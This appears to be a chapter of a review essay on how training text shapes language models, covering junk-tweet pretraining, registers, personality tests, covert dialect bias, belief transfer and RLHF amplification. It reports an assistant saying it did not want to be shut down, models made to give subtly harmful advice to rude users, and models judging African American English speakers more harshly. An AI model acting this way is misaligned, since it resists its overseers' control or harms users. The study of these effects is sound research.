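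Xing and colleagues have softened their main claim. In the first version of their paper, where control tweets could have up to 500 reactions and the control score was 74.9, they concluded that data quality is "a causal driver" of declining capability. In the latest version, they say that social effects of data "could be" a causal driver in continual pretraining. The softer claim fits the evidence better because, although the researchers chose the training text, each choice changed several properties at once.

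### Length and popularity tested separately

Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on tweets selected by length alone or by popularity alone. The table shows how much worse the models trained on junk tweets scored than their controls on each test.

| Selected by | Science questions, with reasoning | Long texts | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 10.0 | 16.9 | 28.6 |
| Popularity only | 16.6 | 13.7 | 6.4 |
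| Both | 14.9 | 18.7 | 20.8 |

Tweet length mattered more for long texts and harmful requests, and popularity mattered more for reasoning. Popular tweets of any length lowered the science score to 54.1, below the score for tweets that were both popular and short.

The training text doesn't include the number of reactions a tweet received, so the effect of popularity must come from differences in wording or content between popular and ignored tweets. Automatic classifiers found more anger, toxicity and negative sentiment in the short, popular tweets than in their controls, and the short, popular tweets also used words like "I" and "me" more often. Xing and colleagues call these differences potential explanations and did not test them individually. Popular tweets may also cover different subjects, or depend more often on a picture or news event that the model has no information about.

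Carelessness is another possible explanation, but the experiment didn't measure it. If celebrities' and companies' staff wrote many of the popular tweets, the junk set could even be more carefully written than the set of tweets that nobody reacted to.

### Skipped reasoning and incomplete recovery

Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify Llama's wrong answers on the science questions. The most common failure was answering without any reasoning, and others included reasoning without a plan and abandoning a plan halfway. They call these failures "thought-skipping". Llama gave no reasoning in 84% of its wrong answers after training on short, popular tweets, but the share was also above 70% in every other group in the main comparison.

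Shortness alone does not explain all of this. In a separate analysis, a model trained on short tweets of any popularity gave no reasoning in 30% of its wrong answers, compared with 75% for the model trained on short, popular tweets. The analysis classified only wrong answers, so it does not show how often a model skipped the reasoning and still answered correctly.

The models may have learned to write briefly more than they lost the ability to reason. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama trained on junk text scored only 4.6 points below the control on the same science questions, compared with 14.9 points below with reasoning. In another test, GPT-4o-mini criticised the damaged model's answers and the model revised them. After six rounds, its rate of skipped reasoning had fallen to about that of the untouched model. When the damaged model criticised its own answers instead, its error rate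 rose. These results don't settle the question, because GPT-4o-mini also supplied facts and logic that the damaged model may have lacked.

Further training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the damaged Llama on up to 50,000 instructions and answers, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk tweets. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points worse than the untouched model on the science questions, 9 points worse on long texts and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests. Continued pretraining on clean web pages or control tweets helped less.

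The researchers conclude that the effect is deeply internalised. That may be too strong, because the untouched model is a demanding standard that models trained on ordinary web pages or long tweets also failed to meet. The instructions came from Alpaca, a dataset whose answers are mostly brief and rarely show worked reasoning, so it was poorly suited to teaching a model to reason at length again. A developer trying to restore that ability would probably use far more examples, with worked solutions.

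### One model's "psychopathy"

The original Llama model scored 2.2 out of 100 for psychopathy on TRAIT, a personality test in which the model chooses what to do in everyday situations. It scored 75.7 after training on short, popular tweets and 39.7 after training on the control tweets instead, so about half of the increase occurred even without the short, popular ones.

The score did not rise steadily with the proportion of junk, either. An equal mixture of junk and control tweets gave 29.4, lower than control tweets alone. Under the second definition of junk, the score was 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80% junk and 46.1 with 100% junk.

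None of the Qwen models showed a similar jump. After training on short, popular tweets, they scored 1.1, 12.2 and 2.1, with the third model falling from 21.5. Training on popular tweets therefore does not generally cause the change seen in Llama's answers.

### Registers of web text

Tweets are an unusual kind of text, and comparing many kinds can teach researchers more about the manner of writing. Linguists call the variety of language used in a particular situation, such as recipes, sermons or interviews, a "register". In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to sort a large web crawl by register. They then trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model from scratch on each register, using about 100 billion tokens per model. Unlike Xing and colleagues, they did not alter a finished model, so the results reflect what each kind of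 text teaches.

The table shows average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests of common sense, reasoning and knowledge. Random guessing would score about 31%.

| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All registers, in their natural proportions | 45.7 |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2 |
| Opinion, including reviews, opinion blogs and sermons | 44.7 |
| Instructions and recipes | 44.7 |
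| Narrative, including news and personal blogs | 44.1 |
| Discussion forums | 43.1 |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2 |
| News articles only | 41.8 |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3 |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8 |

This order does not match how much care people usually put into each register. News articles usually go through an editor, but the model trained on them did worse than the one trained on forum discussions. Training on opinion blogs and reviews, which mostly have no editor, gave better results than either. Poets and songwriters may revise more than anyone, but training on their texts produced the worst model.

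How closely the training text resembles the tests explains the results better. As Myntti and colleagues point out, none of the tests measures poetic ability. Instructions and recipes gave some of the best results on a test of physical common sense and on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test with many passages from how-to articles. The same text gave some of the worst results on tests of general knowledge. Narrative helped with questions about social situations but hardly helped with difficult science questions.

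Mixing registers worked better still. A mixture of instructions, descriptions and pages that combine instruction with information scored 46.6%. Adding opinion raised this to 47.5%, the best result in the study. Adding narrative reduced it to 47.2%, and adding forum discussions as well reduced it to 46.4%. The forum posts may have done harm, or they may have taken space from more useful text, because the total amount of training stayed the same. Differences of about a point are also small when only one model was trained on each mixture.

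A register combines purpose, audience, subject and editing, so the study cannot separate the effect of how a text is written from the effect of its topic. Labels such as "personal blog" and "interviews and speeches" also cover both hasty and heavily revised texts. The scores do not support removing forums and keeping news on the grounds that news is written more deliberately, but the tests do not measure accuracy about current events, where editing might matter most.

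### Domain text and personality tests

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, tested whether different kinds of text give a model different personalities. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on 11 combinations of sources, each with about 69 million tokens. They gave the resulting models names such as Legal Analyst, for one trained on American court documents, and Literary Classicist, for one trained on old books. Each model then answered about 1,000 personality test items on a scale from 1 to 5. The test measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

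The shifts were small compared with the spread of the answers. The largest was in extraversion, which fell from 3.33 to 2.91 in two models, while the standard deviation of the answers was usually between 1.1 and 1.5. The original model's averages ranged from 3.07 to 3.33, with standard deviations from 1.32 to 1.44. Picking answers from 1 to 5 at random would give an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the original model probably had little measurable personality. If each trait had about 200 items, chance alone could easily produce differences of 0.2 between two models.

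Extraversion fell in all 11 models, whether they were further trained on court documents, novels or computer code. As with Llama's psychopathy score, part of the change seems to come from further training on any text. Only the differences between the models can show an effect of the particular text, and those are smaller.

Wang and colleagues also claim a causal link between features of the training text, such as how often it uses commands, and the model's personality. The evidence does not support this, because there are only 11 combinations of sources, and each differs from the others in topic, vocabulary, sentence length and much else. Their example of text full of commands is the mathematical combination, where commands were about twice as common as in any other. But one of its two sources, DM Mathematics, consists of exercises that a computer program generated from templates, so those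 commands do not reflect a human habit, careful or careless. The researchers also attribute the high agreeableness of the model trained on this combination to mathematicians' use of "we", but its score was only 0.07 points above the original model's.

In the same study, the original model scored 69.8% on health questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A model trained further on biomedical journal articles and Wikipedia scored 62.1%, while one trained further on office emails, Stack Exchange answers and discussions on the technology forum Hacker News scored 68.7%. The journal articles and encyclopedia entries lowered the score more, even though they matched the subject of the questions and such text goes through far more revision than emails and forum posts. The study does not pursue this comparison, but the forum text may have lowered the score less because its questions and answers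 resemble the format of the test.

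## Attitudes that writing conveys without stating them

A text can convey an attitude that its writer never states. A health economist who calls every nurse "she" can suggest that nursing is women's work without saying so, and might deny believing it.

A covert association is a link between a group and a trait that shows in someone's decisions or wording, even though they deny it when asked directly. A filter that looks for hostile claims will miss most covert associations, though it will catch many stated opinions.

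Writers can convey an attitude deliberately without stating it. A novelist, for example, may spend a morning looking for a gesture that shows a character's boredom without naming it. Researchers often call unstated attitudes "implicit", a word that blurs the difference between unstated and unreflective. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, point out that in psychology an implicit attitude comes from automatic mental processing, whereas an indirect measure is one that does not ask people to report their attitude. When AI researchers write about a model's "implicit bias", they usually mean only that they measured it indirectly.

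### Why prediction rewards guessing about the writer

Training text rarely describes its writer's mood, beliefs or aims, but these affect what the writer says next. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express this as a mixture. If z stands for the writer's unstated state of mind, then

p(next words | text so far) = Σ p(next words | text so far, z) · p(z | text so far),

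where the sum runs over every possible z. The last term is a guess about the writer, and each new phrase can improve it.

Suppose that half of the landlords on a forum distrust their tenants. The distrustful ones use the phrase "these people" in 40% of their posts, and the others use it in 5%. Distrustful landlords go on to recommend a larger deposit 60% of the time, and the others 20%. Across all posts, 40% recommend a larger deposit, but if a post contains "these people", the chance that its writer is distrustful is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%, and the chance of a larger deposit rises to 56%. A model that uses the phrase to predict the recommendation will predict the text better than one that always assigns it a 40% chance, so training favours the first model even if no landlord has written that tenants are dishonest.

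The equation describes the text but doesn't specify how a model predicts it. A model could learn a direct link between the phrase and the deposit without representing a landlord.

A model can also guess a writer's attitude without adopting it. A base model can continue one post as a distrustful landlord and the next as a trusting one. Post-training then gives the model a single assistant's voice, which Kang and colleagues argue depends much less on the context. The attitudes in the training text that matter for users are the ones that end up in that voice.

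### Associations in word embeddings

Early evidence came from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. An algorithm computes each word's numbers from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, compared embeddings with results from the Implicit Association Test. In that test, people sort words by pressing keys. Someone who sorts "tulip" faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words seems to associate flowers with pleasantness. For embeddings, Caliskan and colleagues replaced speed with cosine similarity. The association of a word w is

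s(w) = average cos(w, pleasant words) − average cos(w, unpleasant words),

and the difference between flowers and insects is

d = (average s of the flowers − average s of the insects) / standard deviation of s over all the flowers and insects.

If the flowers average 0.08, the insects −0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.08, then d is 1.5. The same formula works for other groups of words, such as first names common among white and Black Americans.

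*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) reports that embeddings computed from ordinary web text reproduced every human association that Caliskan and colleagues tested, including those about race and gender. Because people wrote this text for their own purposes, the result is more relevant to real training data than an experiment with invented text would be.

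However, an embedding combines every use of a word in its training text, including open insults, crime reports and habitual phrasing, so it cannot show how much of an association came from attitudes that writers left unstated. Some associations also reflect facts. Caliskan and colleagues found that the link between an occupation and female words closely followed the share of women in that occupation.

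The human test has a similar ambiguity. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) describe a long dispute about whether the test measures hidden personal prejudice or the statistical patterns that people pick up from their surroundings. If the second view is right, people and embeddings give similar results because they learn from similar patterns, and neither result is strong evidence of what any individual wants or endorses.

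### Judging people by their dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King showed language models short texts in either African American English or Standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. They adapted a technique from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects.

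The models associated African American English with more negative traits. Given the same content in the two dialects, they were also more likely to assign the speaker of African American English to a lower-status job, convict them of a crime and sentence them to death. Yet when asked directly about African Americans, the models described them fairly positively. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the gap was especially wide for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Human feedback seems to have changed what these models said about race much more than how they responded to dialect.

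Many of the test texts were real tweets. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), who use the same 2,019 pairs in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, explain that researchers picked out tweets that a demographic model classed as African American English with 99.9% confidence, then paid crowdworkers to rewrite them in Standard American English. If the crowdworkers also tidied up slang or spelling, part of the gap would reflect formality rather than dialect.

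The tests also don't show where in training the bias arose. Prejudiced writing is one possible source, but *Dialect vs Demographics* mentions two others. Quality filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, leaving it in as little as 0.007% of the documents in some large datasets, and reward models often score it lower. A model could therefore learn to treat the dialect as a sign of poor work even if few of the remaining documents conveyed contempt for its speakers.

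The pattern was still present in early 2026. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 pairs of texts written for the study. Each pair had the same content in the two dialects, and the models answered yes-or-no questions about it. They called the African American English version professional 77 percentage points less often, and judged its writer hireable 31 points less often and intelligent 18 points less often. The gaps in hireability and intelligence are stronger evidence of prejudice than the gap in professionalism, because many people would call any text with "ain't" in it unprofessional.

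Names had much smaller effects than dialect, and the hiring bias was reversed. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias auditors most often look for. If so, a test that only swapped names on job applications would miss the penalty for dialect.

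Kondapally and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4o. The gap between the dialects grew when a model was given both versions of a tweet side by side, as it might be when ranking job candidates. It also grew when the prompt named the dialects. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann's result, but Hofmann and colleagues had named a racial group, and developers may have trained models to be more careful about race than about dialect names.

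### Models that reject stereotypes but act on them

Xuechunzi Bai, Angelina Wang, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the Implicit Association Test for chatbots. The model receives a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and must write either "Ben" or "Julia" next to each. Its score is

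share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1.

A score of 1 means that every choice fits the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means that every choice goes against it. Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes on models that showed little bias when asked directly, and found significant bias in the expected direction for 15. The models also favoured the stereotype when they had to choose between people for a role or task, not only when they associated words.

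Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models, using only stereotypes that had previously shown consistent bias. Their averages are therefore higher than a fair sample of stereotypes would give. They also compared models that answered immediately with models that first reasoned step by step.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
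| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the score for Claude. The fall for OpenAI's models may have other causes, because o3 and GPT-4.1 are separate models. Reasoning does not seem to override associations in general, because it did not weaken those tested in a second experiment. That experiment used neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often comes before words like "damage". A likely explanation for the difference is that reasoning lets some models recognise a stereotype and apply what post-training taught them about it.

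Oldenhof and colleagues found higher scores when they tested associations with Straattaal, a Dutch street language that mixes in words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. They had models match street words and standard Dutch words with names typical of people with or without a migration background. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05.

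Oldenhof and colleagues then gave the same task to 40 Dutch people, who averaged 0.84. In 100 of 160 rounds, participants assigned every street word to one group and every standard word to the other. They had apparently noticed the two categories and sorted by them deliberately rather than automatically. Linguists have also documented that Straattaal arose among young people from migrant communities. A high score may therefore show only that a model associates the words with the people who use them, not that it is biased against those people.

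*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), a question-answering test, comes closer to measuring unfair judgements. For example, a model might read that Person A has wrinkles and Person B has smooth skin, that the two met in a park, and that one was helping the other to remember something. It must then identify who has trouble remembering things. If the text does not settle the matter, the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is the share of questions on which the model guesses, multiplied by how far its guesses lean towards the stereotype, on a scale from −1 to 1.

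Eight open-weight models had an average bias score of 0.05 when the text named the groups ("the old man") and 0.31 when it only hinted at them. Llama 3.3 70B guessed on 79% of the questions with hints, and roughly three quarters of its guesses matched the stereotype. When the hints were irrelevant, such as owning a blue pen, the open-weight models nearly always answered "unknown". Bias was highest for caste, at 0.60, and lowest for gender, which researchers have studied far more.

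Three commercial models did much better with hints. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.10, GPT-5-mini 0.09 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.03. GPT-5-mini still guessed more than half the time, but its guesses leaned only slightly towards the stereotype. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, because these are small, cheap models, and larger open-weight models were no less biased than smaller ones.

The 2026 results therefore depend heavily on the test. Commercial models have largely stopped choosing stereotyped answers to questions like those of Vedula and colleagues, but they still judged writers by dialect in Törnberg's test. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. All of them test finished models whose training data the researchers did not control, so they cannot show which texts a model's associations came from.

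### Ten models trained on brief reactions

Researchers can control the data by writing it themselves or having a model write it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested a prediction from Aaron Beck's theory of depression, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes many responses, including the automatic thoughts that come to mind when something happens, a person's rules for living, how they cope, what they notice and how they explain events. If a language model learns only the automatic thoughts, its other responses might change too.

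The training set began with 173 everyday situations that a psychiatrist adapted from clinical cases. GPT-4o then wrote short first-person reactions to each situation as someone who believed they were worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. It also wrote neutral reactions. There were about 343 reactions for each of the six beliefs, and at most 1.2% of them contained a word that named the belief. Someone who feels incapable might react to a late bus by thinking they should have planned better, which hints at the belief without stating it.

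Wu and colleagues trained ten open-weight models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, separately on each belief. They then tested the models with a questionnaire, written by clinicians, that had 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one for every belief. Nine clinicians who did not know the intended answers matched 79.5% of the replies to the right belief. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as a model's choice, so the models did not write anything in this test.

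Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training on a belief's automatic thoughts, they chose that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on the kinds of response they had not been trained on. This increase was about as large as the increase for automatic thoughts themselves.

#### The controls

Several simpler explanations could account for such a shift, and Wu and colleagues tested four.

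The first was that any training of this kind would have the same effect. In three of the models, they compared versions trained on each belief with a version trained on neutral reactions. The version trained on a belief chose it more often in every comparison. This control was needed because training on neutral reactions alone had raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points.

The second was overlap in wording. No reply in the questionnaire appeared in the training set, and removing the most similar situations and replies hardly changed the results. Replies that resembled the training text shifted more, but the least similar third still shifted by 15 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

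The third possibility was that a few revealing sentences caused the whole shift. Two language models rated how easily a reader could guess the belief from each sentence, and the researchers trained Llama only on the harder half. The shift was about 4 points smaller than with the easier half, but it spread to the other kinds of response in much the same proportion.

A general change of mood doesn't explain the results, because it would have led the models to choose the three negative beliefs equally often. The trained belief made up 46% to 52% of their choices of a negative belief, compared with 33% by chance. "Unlovable" was an exception, since training on it increased choices of "worthless" even more. The clinicians also often confused these two beliefs.

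A further test weakens the claim that the models acquired a belief. Wu and colleagues measured how much Llama favoured each reply after the empty prompt "Say something" and subtracted this from its questionnaire score. The shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of the shift therefore came from a general tendency to favour certain kinds of reply, regardless of the situation. A person with a core belief would presumably respond more strongly to events related to it.

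#### "I don't know"

The effect on factual questions is harder to explain as a preference for certain replies. Wu and colleagues took 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and added the option "I don't know". They compared models trained on "incapable" reactions with models trained on "capable" ones, using only questions that both answered correctly without the extra option. The "incapable" models assigned "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" models did. In one version of Llama, the probabilities were 9.8% and 3.1%.

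The models had few examples of the phrase to copy, since only 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions contained it. The researchers had predicted that this pair of beliefs would show the largest effect, and it did in all five sets of trained models, though these sets came from only three of the ten models. The ratio compares two trained versions, so some of it may come from "capable" training making a model less likely to admit ignorance. In Gemma, the other two negative beliefs raised the probability of "I don't know" by more than half as much as the "incapable" belief did, which suggests that general negativity contributed there.

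#### Someone else's thoughts

Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in other ways. The table shows how many points the untrained kinds of response shifted in three models.

| The sentences appeared as | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts of a man called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
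| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Attributing the thoughts to Sam reduced the effect by about a quarter at most. Models trained on Sam's thoughts also changed their answers about Sam slightly more than their answers about themselves. Grammatical person cannot explain the order in the table, because the first-person thought record had less effect than the reports about Sam. Wu and colleagues conclude that the most important factor is whether the model produces the sentences as its own side of a conversation. This is the most plausible reading, but it is not certain because the four formats also differ in other ways.

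Most pretraining text is by and about other people, so it resembles the lower rows of the table more than the first. If the result carries over, such text would affect an assistant less than example answers do, but still have some effect.

#### From GPT-4o's text to human text

In Beck's theory, automatic thoughts are a clear example of what people produce without reflection. In this experiment, however, GPT-4o wrote the thoughts on request and software screened them. The experiment shows that text that seldom states a belief can still shift a model towards it, but it cannot show that people's own hurried reactions do so.

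Human text may have a weaker effect, because every reaction in a training set came from one belief, whereas a web crawl mixes the reactions of millions of people. When Wu and colleagues replaced part of a training set with reactions from other negative beliefs, the shift became less specific than when they used neutral replacements.

People's beliefs are also less clear-cut than GPT-4o's imitations of them. Wu and colleagues gave a short Chinese version of the questionnaire to 515 adults. How often someone chose a belief for one kind of response correlated only weakly (0.21) with how often they chose it for another. The three negative beliefs were almost impossible to tell apart in these answers. Text from real people might therefore teach a model general gloom or confidence more readily than any particular belief.

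### A dislike of spreadsheets

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes another experiment, in which only the narration conveys a character's attitude. The researchers generated short stories about one person helping another with either a spreadsheet or an emotional problem. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the dialogue, in which the helper always gives good advice and expresses no preference. Another model, Kimi-K2, added the narration. In one set of stories, the helper's body language suggests that they like spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support. In a second set it suggests the reverse, and in a third it suggests neither. One helper who dislikes spreadsheets freezes while typing when the subject comes up, then says "Absolutely" and explains what to do.

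Two language models checked the narration, and the researchers removed any story in which either found a stated preference. They then trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each type and asked it, in an ordinary chat, which of two tasks it would prefer. The table shows the percentage of times it chose the first task in each pair.

| Trained on | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic problems over comforting books and films |
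|---|---|---|
| No stories | 36 | 38 |
| Neutral stories | 43 | 36 |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66 | 61 |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16 | 32 |

The stories hinted at a character's feelings, and the model turned those hints into an explicit choice that no character made. A similar experiment with Latin and botany had the same result.

The evidence is stronger for a liking than for a dislike. The helpers who disliked spreadsheets also liked giving emotional support, so the fall to 16% could come from either attitude. The apparent dislike hardly spread to logic problems, where the figure was 32%, close to the 36% for neutral stories. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, stories about a dislike lowered the figure only from 24% to 19%, and neutral stories also lowered it substantially. Stories about a liking raised it to 67%.

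### Which characters an assistant copies

To find out which characters in its training stories an assistant takes after, researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different quirks. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters about crows. After training on equal numbers of both kinds of story, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. Swapping the animals showed that the difference was not due to bees being easier to learn.

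The gap was smaller, at about 30% versus 20%, when both characters were polite and one gave help while the other asked for it. The model had also learned the less successful quirks, since it mostly produced the dismissive characters' quirk when the researchers instructed it to be dismissive. It thus seems to have learned from the stories what each kind of character does and then, as the assistant, behaved like the kind it most resembled.

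In another set of stories, the helpers differed only in the name of the university on their mugs, sweatshirts or diplomas. GPT-4.1 adopted the quirk of helpers from places like Yale and Cambridge in 49.6% of conversations, and that of helpers from less prestigious universities in 21.7%. Stories about moral philosophy similarly moved the model's answers towards whichever view the elite characters defended. The researchers do not know why. The model may adopt these characters' traits because it writes like an expert and so resembles them, or it may give more weight to prestigious sources.

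A model can also learn behaviour that is rare in its training data. In a set of 6,000 stories, 100 showed a helper who gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training on the set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice to 16% of rude users and to no polite ones, but in some of these cases the model may have been giving in to an angry user. In a stricter test, where the insult had nothing to do with the advice, 100 such stories had almost no effect, while 2,000 led to harmful recommendations in 8% to 64% of cases, depending on the question.

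All the stories were synthetic and much less subtle than most fiction. A university's name appeared on some object five to eight times in a few hundred words. In most experiments, each story was also presented as the assistant's answer to a user's request, and Wu and colleagues found that text has its largest effect when a model learns it as its own reply. The stories still had an effect on a base model trained on them as plain documents, but it weakened substantially when the researchers mixed in text like that used in pretraining.

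The closest evidence from real pretraining text comes from data attribution, which estimates which training examples caused a given output. *Story Imprinting* cites 2023 work by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who examined an answer in which an assistant said it did not want to be shut down. One of the documents estimated to have influenced the answer most was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. This fits the idea that assistants pick up attitudes from human characters in similar situations, but it is a single example, and nobody retrained the model without the document to check. It is still unknown whether a novelist's careful hints or a landlord's careless phrase would change an assistant's attitudes when diluted among trillions of other words.

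## When a model exaggerates its data

A model copies a pattern if the pattern is about as strong in its output as in its training data. It amplifies the pattern if it is stronger in the output, and creates the pattern if it appears in the output but not in the data. Which of these a study finds depends on its baseline, and studies often use different baselines.

Suppose that people on a forum keep asking whether to confront a noisy neighbour. In the training data, 60% of the replies advise saying nothing and 40% advise speaking up. The writers may still be evenly divided, if those who favour silence write three replies for every two from the others. A survey of the whole population might find that only 45% favour silence. A chatbot that advises silence 60% of the time therefore matches its training data, but it exaggerates the support for silence among the writers, and even more so among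 the public.

To show that a model amplifies a pattern in its training corpus, researchers have to count how often the pattern occurs there, which outsiders can do for Olmo 3 but not for most commercial models. To compare the model with the people who wrote the corpus, they have to count each writer once, and to compare it with people in general, they need answers to the same question from a representative survey. Showing that a model has created a pattern is hardest, because the pattern could appear anywhere in the pretraining text or the post-training data. Some researchers use the base model as a rough substitute for the corpus, since pretraining pushes the model towards reproducing the corpus's frequencies.

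### Sampling and choosing the likeliest answer

A model can exaggerate a pattern that it has learned perfectly. Suppose 60% of the answers to a question in the training data advise saying nothing, and a chatbot learns that proportion exactly. If it samples its answers according to the probabilities it learned, about 60% of users will get that advice. If it always gives the most likely answer, all of them will, even though the model's parameters are the same.

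Developers can choose something in between with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16 before rescaling, which gives a split of 69/31. (Ranking algorithms exaggerate small gaps in click rates in a related way, by averaging clicks and keeping only the order.)

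Whether this exaggeration does harm depends on the question. If 60% of the texts that state a liquid's boiling point get it right, a model that always chooses the most likely answer will be more accurate than its data. But if the question is about dealing with a neighbour, millions of people will get the same advice, even though the people who wrote the replies in the training data disagreed.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

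Post-training can change the probabilities themselves. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate chatbot answers tend to favour familiar, conventional text, a preference they call typicality bias. They base this on psychological findings that people like things they have seen before and judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process.

A slight bias of this kind can have a large effect. In RLHF, the trained model π maximises its average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π_ref. The size of the penalty is β times the average of log(π/π_ref). If p is the probability of advising silence, and the two pieces of advice earn rewards r(silence) and r(speaking), training maximises

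p·r(silence) + (1 − p)·r(speaking) − β[p·log(p/0.6) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/0.4)].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = (0.6/0.4) · e^((r(silence) − r(speaking))/β).

If both answers earn the same reward, p stays at 0.6. Now suppose that the answers are equally good, but that raters' taste for familiar text adds α·log π_ref to the reward. The difference in reward is then α·log(0.6/0.4), and the equation becomes

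p/(1 − p) = (0.6/0.4)^(1 + α/β).

The trained model therefore follows π_ref raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the power is 5. Since 1.5⁵ is about 7.6, the split becomes about 88/12. A penalty four times as large would reduce the power to 2 and the split to 69/31, the same split as sampling from π_ref at a temperature of 0.5.

With α = 0.4, the difference in reward is only 0.16, so raters would choose the more familiar of the two answers about 54% of the time. Training turns this weak preference into an 88% majority because the penalty for drifting is small compared with the bias.

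#### How strong is the bias?

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, measuring how typical each answer is by its probability under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with estimates for α of 0.57 and 0.65. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as it went from one standard deviation less typical than the other answer to one standard deviation more typical.

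A typical answer may be better organised or easier to follow than an equally correct but less typical one. Some of the estimated effect of familiarity could therefore be a reasonable preference for clear writing. The estimate also pools all the raters, so it does not show whether careful raters are less biased than hurried ones.

The estimate of α also doesn't match the derivation, where α multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer. The researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token. For two 100-token answers, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.1, the power is then only 1.06, and a 60/40 split between the two answers becomes 61/39. The measurements support the direction of the effect, but they do not show that typicality bias turns 60/40 into 88/12 in commercial chatbots.

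In another test, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. This evidence is weaker because the test does not control for correctness, and because GPT-4 rather than people rated one of the datasets.

### Narrower answers without human comparisons

Typicality bias cannot be the only reason chatbots repeat themselves. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. It chose 42 in 78% of attempts when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

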